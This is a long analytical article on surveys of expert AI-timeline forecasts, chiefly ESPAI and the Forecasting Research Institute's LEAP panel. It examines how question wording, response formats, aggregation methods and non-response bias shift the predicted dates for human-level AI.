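AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, surveying 1,580 researchers. It was still preparing the results in October 2025, and the report came out in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The phrase "sooner than we thought" suggests that expectations moved earlier again, but not by how much, or whether the change concerns HLMI or narrower achievements. AI Impacts describes this round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own list gives 2,778 respondents for the previous round. Because publication took so long, even the newest ESPAI answers predate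 the large advances of 2025 and 2026.

### LEAP's forecast of AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026, in the panel's eighth wave of questions. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If this happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

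The 2050 date applies only if AGI comes this century, so comparing it with ESPAI's 2047 doesn't show that experts have become slightly more cautious since 2023. Suppose two panelists both answer 2050, but one is 95% sure that AGI will come before 2100 and the other only 55% sure. The first gives AGI a chance of nearly 48% by 2050, while the second gives it less than 28%. The second panelist's even-odds date would be close to the end of the century, and someone who gave AGI only a 45% chance before 2100 would have no even-odds date this century.

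Someone who holds exactly the median views would put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2039 and, assuming it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, at 50% by about 2057. This conversion is rough, because the experts who gave the median probability may not be the ones who gave the median year. By this conversion, LEAP's experts give a 20% chance eight years later than the 2023 ESPAI respondents did, and a 50% chance about ten years later. That is surprising, because LEAP's experts answered two and a half years after the ESPAI respondents and their milestone leaves out physical work.

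Part of the gap between LEAP and ESPAI comes from how the organisers combine the answers. The LEAP figures are medians, while ESPAI averages everyone's probabilities, and a minority who expect HLMI very soon can raise an average without affecting the median. But using the median barely changed the 50% date for HLMI in Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 ESPAI, so the method explains the gap at 20% better than the gap at 50%.

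The groups also differ, since LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers as well as people who build AI systems. The LEAP question, as the Forecasting Research Institute presents it, doesn't include ESPAI's assumption that there will be no major disruption, so panelists who fear a war have reason to give later dates.

LEAP's standard of performance is also high, and a system must meet it in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation can delay AGI. An AI that outperformed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers but not the best tenth of psychotherapists would fall short. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's article also describes the milestone more loosely, as a system that beats "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This is a different milestone, because it sets a higher standard for each task but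 doesn't mention every occupation.

### When panelists agree that AGI exists

The LEAP question is about when more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists, rather than directly about when it will exist. Forecasters use questions like this when no measurement could settle the matter. Nobody is going to test a system against professionals from 2025 on every task in every office occupation, so the organisers use the panel's own judgement to decide whether the forecast came true.

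A respondent therefore has to forecast opinion as well as technology. Suppose a system meets the definition in 2045, but panelists argue about whether it outperforms the best teachers and diplomats. If only 40% of them accept it as AGI that year and 60% do by 2048, the answer to the question is 2048. A system that was brilliant at most office work might also persuade a majority before it met the definition in every occupation. Experts have disagreed about AI's abilities for decades, so a delay seems more likely than a premature verdict, but the published medians don't show how long a delay the panelists allowed for.

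The same doubt applies to the 80% figure. Someone who was certain that AGI would arrive by 2060 might still answer 90%, in case the panel never reached a majority. So we can't treat all of the missing 20 percentage points as doubt about the technology.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year project, but the question runs to 2100. Few of today's panelists will be available to vote in the 2090s. Respondents presumably imagined a similar panel of future experts, and each may have imagined a different one.

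The institute has already misreported answers to a question about the panel's future opinions. In an earlier wave, it described several scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of panelists would later say each one best matched reality. It then reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. The blogger titotal explained the error in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected its report.

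For example, if every panelist gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects everyone to agree afterwards about what happened, each will expect the share who later choose "rapid" to be either 0% or 100%, with 0% more likely. Panelists who answer with the most likely share will all write 0%, despite thinking the chance is 30%. Answers can also be too high. A panelist who considers rapid progress impossible but expects a fifth of the panel to misjudge events will write 20%.

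The AGI question avoids this error because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, which is an event. It also lets panelists choose any year instead of offering them scenarios. Another criticism of the earlier question, on the same page as titotal's explanation, was that even its slowest scenario assumed more progress than many forecasters expected, which may have biased the answers upwards.

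### How views have moved since 2025

The institute's article on the eighth wave gives no earlier answer to the AGI question, so it can't show whether the panel's date has moved. It does compare answers to a related question from the summer of 2025, about how much AI will matter by 2040. Panelists assigned probabilities to the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans.

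Over nine months, the average impact that experts expected rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a scale of importance. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the general public's hardly changed. Of all the participants, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. These changes are much smaller than the thirteen-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI rounds, although points on this scale don't convert into years.

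On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact will reach level 9 or 10 by 2040. Their median answers imply only about a 20% chance that the panel will agree by 2039 that AGI exists. Averages and medians are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that some experts expect AI to matter as much as agriculture did before most of their colleagues would call it AGI.

The panel answered these questions about six months before METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that roughly 80% of the speed-up came from AI itself. METR's estimate of the speed-up led Lifland and colleagues to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. As recently as August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the team, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. LEAP's experts might change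 their forecasts much less in response to the same estimate, particularly those whose doubts concern occupations other than AI research.

Surveys about specific abilities also show how far expectations have moved. Attendees of the 2009 AGI conference, who were unusually optimistic for their time, gave machines an even chance of doing Nobel-quality research by 2045. In a survey that Sacher and colleagues published in October 2026, 91% of Anthropic staff and 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, at least fifteen years before the date given in 2009. Anthropic's staff know the newest systems well but also have reasons to believe in their company's work, so the public's figure may be more telling.

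## How much does the date depend on the wording of the question?

In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents put the 50% date for HLMI, when machines can do every task, at 2047, and the 50% date for FAOL, when machines can do every occupation, 69 years later, at 2116. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in each of the three rounds from 2016 to 2023. By comparison, the HLMI date moved by thirteen years between the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

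| Round | HLMI, 50% chance by | FAOL, 50% chance by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

(The original paper on the 2016 round gave a wait of 122 years for FAOL, which would make the date 2138. The 2136 comes from the later paper.)

The organisers assigned the two questions at random, so both groups should have held much the same views about AI, and differences between them don't explain the gap. Few people skipped questions either. According to AI Impacts, 90% of those who saw the most frequently skipped question in 2023, about automating the job of AI researcher, answered it.

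Curve fitting isn't the cause, because the gap is just as clear in the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulated. These are the medians for 2023:

| What respondents estimated | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

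The averaged curves understate this difference at the early end. They reach 10% in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for FAOL, only ten years apart, because a minority who expect FAOL soon pull up the average. The median estimate of when the chance would reach 10% was 35 years later for FAOL than for HLMI.

Even the direction of change in the forecasts depends on the milestone. From 2016 to 2022, the HLMI date moved only one year earlier, while the FAOL date moved 28 years later, which on its own would suggest that researchers had become much more doubtful. Both dates then moved earlier in 2023.

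### Why FAOL comes so much later

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that wording which should make little difference changed the answers. But the two parts of the questionnaire differ in more than the words "task" and "occupation", so several explanations are possible.

Respondents may not think of an occupation as a set of tasks. The word "task" suggests something short and well defined, such as translating a page or writing a function. An occupation also involves deciding what needs doing, keeping a client's trust and answering for mistakes, which respondents might not count as tasks. They could then expect machines to do every task decades before they can do every job, without contradicting themselves.

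Some of the 2016 answers fit this explanation. Grace and colleagues asked when AI would routinely choose and prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. That is close to a full description of a research mathematician's job, but they presented it as a task, and the combined forecast was 43 years. They presented AI research as an occupation, and the forecasts for automating it were 80 years among people who had studied in Europe, 109 for Asia and 124 for North America. The Asian group had put HLMI only 30 years away and the North American group 74, although machines that could do every task could presumably do AI research.

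The gap therefore appears with a single occupation, so it can't be due only to some obscure last job that delays FAOL. The same three groups predicted that truck driving would be automated in 10 to 13 years and surgery in 31 to 46 years, so the word "occupation" doesn't add decades to every forecast.

The questions that come before FAOL may also push the date later. Respondents first date the automation of four jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then name an existing occupation that they think will be among the last to be automated, and date that too. When they reach FAOL, they have already dated a very hard case, and FAOL can't sensibly come sooner. HLMI respondents aren't asked to think of the hardest task, so they may picture typical tasks and overlook the hard ones.

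This explanation is plausible, but it can't be tested with the existing data, because everyone who dated FAOL answered the earlier questions too. The organisers could test it by asking a random half of these respondents the FAOL question without any preamble. They could also ask some HLMI respondents to name and date the hardest task before dating HLMI. If the HLMI date then moved towards 2116, it would suggest that respondents usually overlook difficult cases when they date HLMI.

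Respondents may also fail to notice the logical link between the two milestones. Each person dates only HLMI or FAOL, so nobody has to reconcile the two answers. The results show that the researchers' answers are inconsistent as a group, but not that any individual holds inconsistent beliefs. Asking the same people about both milestones would show how many would change an answer, and which one.

The organisers drew two other explanations from testing the questions on people who talked through their answers aloud. One is that people think of physical work when they imagine automating occupations, but not tasks. This would make FAOL seem harder, because it would seem to require capable robots as well as software.

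The respondents' own examples suggest that their doubts about full automation of labor (FAOL) are mostly about machines' intellectual ability, not about robots. When Grace and colleagues sorted the occupations that people had named as among the last to be automated, the largest category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and the arts, entertainment, sports and media (39). Physical work is not the main difficulty in most of these jobs. All three regional groups in 2016 also expected machines to replace surgeons decades before AI researchers. Researchers may overrate the difficulty of their own work, but that would still be a doubt about intellectual ability.

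The other explanation from the question testing is that some people misread FAOL as a forecast of adoption. Specialists can make this mistake too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* wrongly says that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". If respondents had generally allowed time for employers and regulators to act, we would expect late dates for all occupations, but in 2016 they put truck driving only about a decade away. This misreading probably explains some very late answers but not the whole gap.

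Finally, only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that there will be no major disruption, so anyone who fears a war or a collapse in research has a reason to give a later date for FAOL. But this could explain the whole gap only if respondents thought such disruption very likely. In 2023 the median chance of arrival within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. If disruption were the only reason for the difference, a respondent who gave both answers would have to believe that it would prevent arrival in 14 out of 15 cases where the machines would otherwise have arrived within 20 years.

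The late dates given for automating the job of AI researcher make the first two explanations, a broader idea of what a job involves and the effect of the preliminary questions, more convincing than explanations based on robots or wars, but they don't show how much each contributes.

ESPAI also produces a date less directly, from respondents' estimates of how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI has covered since they began working in it. If someone has worked in an area for 5 years and thinks it covered a fifth of the distance in that time, the rest would take 20 years at the same pace. In 2023, the median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24-year wait for HLMI than to the 93-year wait for FAOL.

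These projections support the HLMI date only weakly, because each covers one area, such as computer vision, while HLMI requires machines to succeed in all of them. The slowest areas therefore matter more than the median. On the other hand, the calculation assumes a steady pace, and 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in their area.

### The objection to quoting only HLMI

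Adamczewski found that articles about the survey usually give only the HLMI date. One objection is that this makes researchers look much more confident than they are. For example, an article might say that experts think human-level AI will probably arrive within its readers' lifetimes. The 2047 date supports this for most readers. But a random sample of the same researchers, asked what looks like nearly the same question, gave a date of 2116, when few of today's adults will be alive.

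The question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) may be a better measure of human-level AI than the one about full automation of labor (FAOL). Respondents may have given later dates for FAOL because of obstacles unrelated to AI's general ability, and the HLMI question leaves those obstacles out.

This reply would be stronger if respondents had mainly doubted the automation of jobs that depend on licences, physical presence or personal contact. AI research needs no licence and little physical work, and nobody insists on a human doing it. Yet in 2016 respondents expected its automation to take 80 years or more. They seem to have doubted that machines would be good enough to do the whole job, which is what a measure of human-level AI should capture. Until somebody tests the explanations properly, it is better to quote 2047 and 2116 together.

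### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

In ESPAI, the date also depends heavily on the form of the answer, even when the milestone stays the same. In the 2023 round, some people were asked how likely HLMI was by each of several set years, and their answers implied a 50% chance by around 2057, 34 years away. Others were asked for the year when HLMI would reach each of several set probabilities, and their answers implied a 50% chance by around 2040, 17 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

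The two forms are logically equivalent, since someone who has decided how likely HLMI is by each future year could use those probabilities to answer either one. The organisers randomly assign each person one form and use it throughout the survey to avoid confusion. With hundreds of people in each half, the two halves should hold nearly the same opinions on average, so a 17-year difference must come mainly from the questions.

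The medians show the same doubling even without fitted curves. Respondents who were asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance gave a median of 20 years. Others were asked how likely HLMI was within a given number of years, and their median was 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. The median wait for a 10% chance was 5 years on one version of the question and 10 on the other.

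The wording also affects forecasts other than those for HLMI. In Adamczewski's example of the retail salesperson, respondents asked for the chance of full automation by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Among those asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. A typical answer from the first group would therefore have been among the most sceptical in the second.

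Grace and colleagues found the effect in every prediction question in the 2016 survey and in their pilot studies. After adjusting for respondents' region, seniority, gender and number of citations, they estimated that naming years for set probabilities shortened a person's median predicted wait for HLMI by about 29%. The data were compatible with anything from almost no reduction to a halving.

It isn't clear why the two forms of the question get different answers. Asking for the year by which HLMI is 90% likely may lead people to assume that it will arrive, and a doubter has to type "never" or a huge number to reject that assumption. When the question sets the years, the same doubter can enter 0%. The set years may also influence the answers, since someone with little idea of when HLMI will arrive might give low, middling and high probabilities to 10, 20 and 40 years because those are the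 dates listed.

Earlier forecasting research had documented the difference but had not clearly shown which form produces more accurate answers, so the organisers give the two equal weight. This is reasonable given the uncertainty, but if one form is accurate and the other biased, the combined date is still wrong by part of the bias.

The effect distorts comparisons between ESPAI rounds less, because each round divides respondents between the forms in the same way. Even the half of the 2023 sample that gave later dates had a wait of 34 years, shorter than the 37 years from the whole 2022 sample. Grace and colleagues also compared only the people in each round who had named years for set probabilities, and found that the waits for both HLMI and FAOL had fallen by far more than chance would explain.

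Comparisons with other surveys need more care because the question forms differ. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to name years for set probabilities, which produces earlier dates than asking for probabilities by set years, while ESPAI combines both forms. This probably explains some of the 11-year difference between the dates given by the most-cited authors in their survey and by the 2016 ESPAI respondents.

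The format in which people give a probability can also affect their answer, at least when the probability is small. AI Impacts discusses a 2023 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which one group saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave the chance of human extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages. AI Impacts cautions that this result is extreme and the only one of its kind it knows of. The experiment was about extinction, not AI timelines, so it has limited relevance to the dates given for a 50% chance. It is more relevant to answers near zero, such as many of those for FAOL within ten years.

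### The dispute over LEAP's scenario question

The question that the Forecasting Research Institute misreported came from LEAP's first wave in 2025. Panelists estimated what share of the panel would later choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid) for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society.

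The experts' average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The institute first presented the 23% as the chance the average expert gave to the rapid scenario. Its revised announcement, *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, instead says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose that scenario.

A small example shows why a probability and an expected share differ. Suppose that Dana, a member of a panel of 100, thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, Dana expects 90 panelists to recognise it and 10 to choose another scenario. If it doesn't happen, Dana expects 10 panelists to choose "rapid" anyway. On average, then, the number who choose "rapid" will be

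0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10 = 26

Dana's probability of rapid progress is 20%, and the average share is 26%. The most likely share is 10%, because rapid progress probably won't happen. Any of these figures could seem like a sensible answer to someone halfway through a long survey.

Dana's best answer depends on how the organisers score it. It is 26% if they penalise the square of the error, which counts large misses more heavily, and 10% if they penalise the plain size of the error. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* reports that the institute used squared errors. Even then, a reader can't work out what a panelist believes without knowing how reliable that person expects the panel to be. A panelist who answered 23% would think rapid progress only about 16% likely if they shared Dana's opinion of the panel, but 23% likely if they expected every panelist to judge correctly.

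A footnote in the institute's original report described another question, the probability that the panel would choose "rapid", which would not have measured the experts' own beliefs either. In titotal's example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects the panel to choose "rapid" with 90% probability if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 36%, mostly because the panel could choose it by mistake in the many more futures without rapid progress.

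Correcting the report couldn't fully fix the result, because respondents had probably misread the question too. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what to estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, later admitted to misreading it. The 23% is therefore probably a mix of expected shares and plain probabilities, in unknown proportions.

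Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected to the phrase "chance of a rapid scenario". Panelists had to predict which of three descriptions would fit best, even if none fit well. If AI outperforms every programmer by 2030 but hasn't cured any cancers, many panelists might reasonably choose "rapid", so the share who choose it doesn't measure the chance that everything in the description will come true.

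Bouchard also criticized even the slow scenario as too ambitious. In that scenario, robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes by the end of 2030, though slowly and with occasional help. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, whom Bouchard considers optimistic about AI, expected a reliable general household robot only in mid-2032. The Metaculus standard was stricter, so the comparison supports the criticism only to a limited extent.

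The institute chose its unusual question partly because the organisers can score the answers by counting the panel's votes in 2030. Ezra Karger, who works on LEAP, added that asking about other people's judgements keeps a forecaster's own stubbornness from affecting the forecast. Someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still accurately predict what the other panelists will say.

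titotal accepted that scoring was useful, but pointed out that a forecast about the panel can't separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the panel. A person who says that the panel has a 50% chance of choosing "rapid" may think rapid progress is 50% likely, or may think that the panelists will answer at random. Karger also argued that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had several pieces of evidence behind it. This is a fair defence of the report, which covered 18 questions, but only a few of them dealt with AI progress in general. The scenario result was one of the likeliest to be quoted alone.

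As a remedy, titotal proposed asking for the two kinds of belief separately. Panelists would first give their own probability for each scenario, then estimate the chance that each scenario will get the most votes, or the share of the panel that will recognise rapid progress if it happens. In 2030, the organisers could score the forecasts about the panel, and they would already have a direct record of what the experts believed about AI.

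## Who answers the surveys, and who is missing?

The dates in the 2023 ESPAI come from the 15% of researchers who replied to an emailed invitation. The other 85% may hold different views, and the organisers did not contact people who work on AI but hadn't published at the chosen venues. Surveys of other groups have produced quite different dates, although they also used different milestones.

### How ESPAI recruits its respondents

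The sampling frame for the 2023 ESPAI, meaning the list of people the organisers wanted to survey, was everyone who had published in 2022 at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. 1,607 emails bounced, leaving 18,459 people who could have replied. The 2,778 who replied were 15% of that group, or just under 13% of all the names.

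The organisers announced the survey in advance, sent at least four reminders and paid $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, for a questionnaire that took a median of 16 minutes. They first tested the payment by offering it to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone. Payment also makes a survey less reliant on people who care about its subject, because it attracts people who want $50 whatever they think about AI.

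The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people with strong opinions. However, it linked to earlier ESPAI results and named some of the organisers, so a curious recipient could have found out more. The description also suggested questions about dates more clearly than questions about risk, so people who enjoy speculating about when machines will overtake humans would probably have guessed that the survey would interest them.

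The expansion from two venues to six in 2023 explains almost none of the 13-year shift in the HLMI date since 2022. The 50% date for HLMI differed by only about three months between authors who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the original venues, and authors who had published only at the new ones. For FAOL, the difference was about six years.

### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

Non-response bias arises when the people who answer differ in their views from those who don't. If r is the share of people who respond, the error in an average is

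bias = (1 − r) × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

Suppose the respondents give HLMI an average chance of 50% by 2047, and the non-respondents would have given it 40%. With a response rate of 15%, the survey's figure is 8.5 percentage points too high. Doubling the response rate to 30% would reduce the error only to 7 points if the two groups still differed as much. If both groups gave the same average, there would be no bias even at a response rate of 1%. A low response rate is therefore a reason to check whether the groups differ, but it isn't evidence that they do.

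Nobody knows what the non-respondents think about HLMI, so the organisers compared them with respondents on other characteristics. They searched public sources for the gender, region, citations, employer and PhD start year of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, all chosen at random. The share of people working in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents. Overall, 15% of the people contacted replied. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of that rate. AI Impacts puts the figure at about 66% for women and 84% for people who did their undergraduate study in Asia, so roughly 10% of the women and 13% of the Asian-educated researchers replied.

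These differences matter only if the groups also disagree about the date. Women were about a tenth of the researchers, so their low response can't have moved the overall date much. Researchers who had studied in Asia were a much larger group, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They made up 39% of the respondents who gave both a date for HLMI and their region of study. With a response rate 84% of the base rate, their true share would be about 46%. Adding the missing seven percentage points would move the overall date earlier by 7% of 11 years, or less than one year. This is a rough estimate, because the overall date isn't a simple weighted average of the group dates, but it suggests that the imbalance has little effect.

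It is unclear which group the 84% figure describes. In the journal paper, Grace and colleagues apply it to "people in Asia", and only the later article from AI Impacts refers to undergraduate study there. A researcher who took a first degree in Beijing and now works in California would belong to the second group but not the first.

Citations and time in the field had no statistically significant effect on predicted HLMI dates, which is some evidence that the missing senior researchers did not skew the results. But these comparisons covered only 200 to 230 people, divided into four groups of roughly 35 to 65, so a real difference of several years could easily go undetected.

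### The criticisms and Grace's replies

In October 2025, Katja Grace answered the main criticisms of ESPAI in an article for AI Impacts. Much of the criticism concerned the survey's questions about human extinction, where the median answer was a 5% or 10% chance, depending on the wording. Several of her replies therefore defend the risk estimates but do little to support the predicted dates for human-level AI.

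Grace responds to the complaint that too few people answered by arguing that 15% is normal or better for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. This defence applies equally to the answers about dates and about risks. A normal response rate shows that the organisers recruited competently, but it doesn't rule out bias, because other surveys with similar rates could be biased too.

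Critics also suspected that the organisers' reputation for worrying about AI had attracted people who share that worry. In 2022, Grace had tried invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford University, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about advanced AI. Every combination got a response rate of 8% or 9% before reminders. Grace admits this wasn't a careful experiment. A logo could also have attracted some people and put off just as many others, which would change the results without changing the response rate.

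The dropout record is better evidence. In 2023, 3,270 people opened the survey, and 492 of them left without answering anything. They could have seen at most the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. If the questions had driven many sceptics away, more people would have left partway through. This supports both the HLMI date and the risk estimates, but it does not cover people who never opened the email.

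Grace's most persuasive reply applies only to estimates of risk. Among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, so people deeply worried about AI can't be responsible for that figure. For timelines, Grace and colleagues break down HLMI dates by region, citations, time in the field and venue, but not by how much thought respondents had given the subject.

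A rough calculation partly fills this gap. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Suppose the enthusiasts were a tenth of the sample and all gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2047. The other respondents would then have averaged about 45%, compared with the full sample's 50%. Removing the enthusiasts would move the 50% date later by a few years, not decades.

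Some people may also refuse to take part because of their opinions. In 2024 the organisers let people who declined give a reason, and 2 of the 12 who gave one wanted to prevent what they saw as harmful consequences of such research. One concern was that it encourages advocacy for slowing AI down, and another was that it draws attention away from present-day problems. Grace guesses that objections like these might explain at most about a tenth of the refusals. People who find long-term questions a distraction probably expect HLMI late, so their absence would make the published date too early. It is harder to guess what opponents of a slowdown would say, since some of them may expect HLMI very soon.

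Another criticism is that AI researchers have no training in forecasting. Grace largely accepts this, and lists the inconsistency of experts' predictions among the survey's main weaknesses. One reason Grace gives for asking them anyway is that many people had assumed nobody in AI was worried about extinction, and even uncertain answers can disprove that. This is a good defence of the risk questions, because it matters in itself that researchers are worried, but not of the questions about dates, whose answers are mainly useful as forecasts. Grace and colleagues also point out that the average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate. But averaging only cancels errors in different directions, and the large effects of wording suggest that many respondents make the same errors.

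Critics have also asked whether the organisers might skew the results to please their funders. The 2023 round received money from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on risks from AI. Grace replies that funding for this work is easy to find and that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then bias the results anyway. The organisers' openness is a better safeguard than their motives, because they registered the 2023 survey and planned analysis in advance and published the anonymised answers, which allowed Adamczewski to reanalyse the dates independently.

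As a further test, Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and comparing their answers with the others'. If the larger payment brought in many reluctant researchers and their HLMI dates matched everyone else's, non-response would be much less of a concern.

### The University College London survey

A University College London survey of AI researchers received answers from 4,260 people, 53% more than ESPAI had in 2023, but it did not ask when human-level AI would arrive (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). The team also drew its sample from a much wider group. They listed 165,226 people who had written AI-related papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before or without formal publication, and emailed a random sample of 99,516 in the summer of 2024. The list included social scientists who study AI and scientists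 who only use it as a tool.

O’Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, while Grace puts it at 4%. Both figures come from the same survey, counted at different stages:

| Stage | University College London, 2024 | ESPAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 99,516 | 20,066 |
| Started or opened the survey | 7,595 (7.6%) | 3,270 (16.3%) |
| Finished | 5,318 (5.3%) | 2,650 (13.2%) |
| Included in the results | 4,260 (4.3%) | 2,778 (13.8%) |

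(The percentages are shares of all emails sent. ESPAI's usual figure of 15% leaves out the emails that bounced. ESPAI also counts people who answered only some of the questions, so its results include more people than finished.)

ESPAI did at least twice as well as the London survey at every stage. The University College London team didn't pay respondents and sent only two reminders, while ESPAI sent at least four, which probably explains much of the difference. The London team notes that another survey of AI scientists, by Bao and colleagues, had a response rate of 8%. The London survey's large sample reduces its sampling error but not its non-response bias. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in their questions were probably more likely to answer.

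They also object to ESPAI on principle, because they think it treats researchers as unusually able to see the future and hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion in the field by asking for probabilities. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, therefore presents the London results as valuable for what they reveal about researchers' perceptions of risk, not for their predictive power. The objection is a fair criticism of headlines that reduce ESPAI to a single year, but less so of the survey itself, since each respondent gives three points on a curve and the published answers show enormous disagreement. Asking people what worries them is a good way to study their concerns, but it can't replace a forecast.

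The London survey had no question about timelines. The closest item was a statement that AGI is inevitable, and 51% of respondents agreed with it, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The survey didn't define AGI, and someone who thinks it inevitable might expect it in 5 years or 500. But the answers do suggest that a sizeable minority of researchers doubt that AGI will ever arrive, a view that ESPAI's gamma curves can't represent.

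### How the date changes with the group

People who attend meetings about AGI tend to expect it sooner than other researchers. The fairest comparison is in Müller and Bostrom's survey, where the AGI attendees and the most-cited authors answered the same question at about the same time, and their answers were ten years apart. Comparing the attendees with the 2016 ESPAI respondents would double the gap, but the two surveys used different milestones.

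Later surveys of specialised groups have given much earlier dates than ESPAI, though none of them used the same question:

| Group | Asked in | Milestone | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conference attendees | 2012–13 | Most professions, at the level of a typical human | 2040 |
| Most-cited AI authors | 2012–13 | Most professions, at the level of a typical human | 2050 |
| ESPAI conference authors | 2023 | Every task (HLMI) | 2047 |
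| ESPAI conference authors | 2023 | Every occupation (FAOL) | 2116 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | More than 90% of roles in the 2025 economy | 2033 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably during 2027 |

The AI safety leaders were attending a small conference on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. According to the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, 59 of them agreed to share their answers publicly. The organisers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. The latest answer was 2045, two years before ESPAI's date for HLMI.

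The definition is close to that of FAOL, but "more than 90%" is much easier to reach than "all". In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the expected wait for machines to do 90% of paid tasks was half as long as the wait for 99%. Halving the wait for FAOL in the 2023 ESPAI would give a date of about 2070, decades after the safety leaders' 2033. Halving the wait for HLMI would give 2035, almost the same as theirs. The size of the difference between the groups therefore depends on which ESPAI question we use. The safety leaders also answered more than two years later, after a period of rapid progress, and they named years for set probabilities, which produces earlier dates.

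How people enter the group is still a strong reason to expect early answers from it. The blogger titotal commented under the survey that people who think AGI is far away have less reason to make AI safety their career. Those who worry about AI's present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend such a conference. Another commenter complained that the organisers had invited people from one intellectual circle and pointed them to essays by its leading members. The organisers accepted that the attendees came largely from this circle but thought many had filled in the survey before reading the essays. Their defence was mostly about questions on priorities and doesn't affect titotal's point about timelines.

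The narrow range of the safety leaders' answers shows that they agree with one another, but each of them may still be uncertain. Another comment on the survey quotes forecasts that two members of the AI Futures Project made in January 2026 for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Daniel Kokotajlo gave it a 10% chance by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195, and Eli Lifland's range ran from 2028 to 2165.

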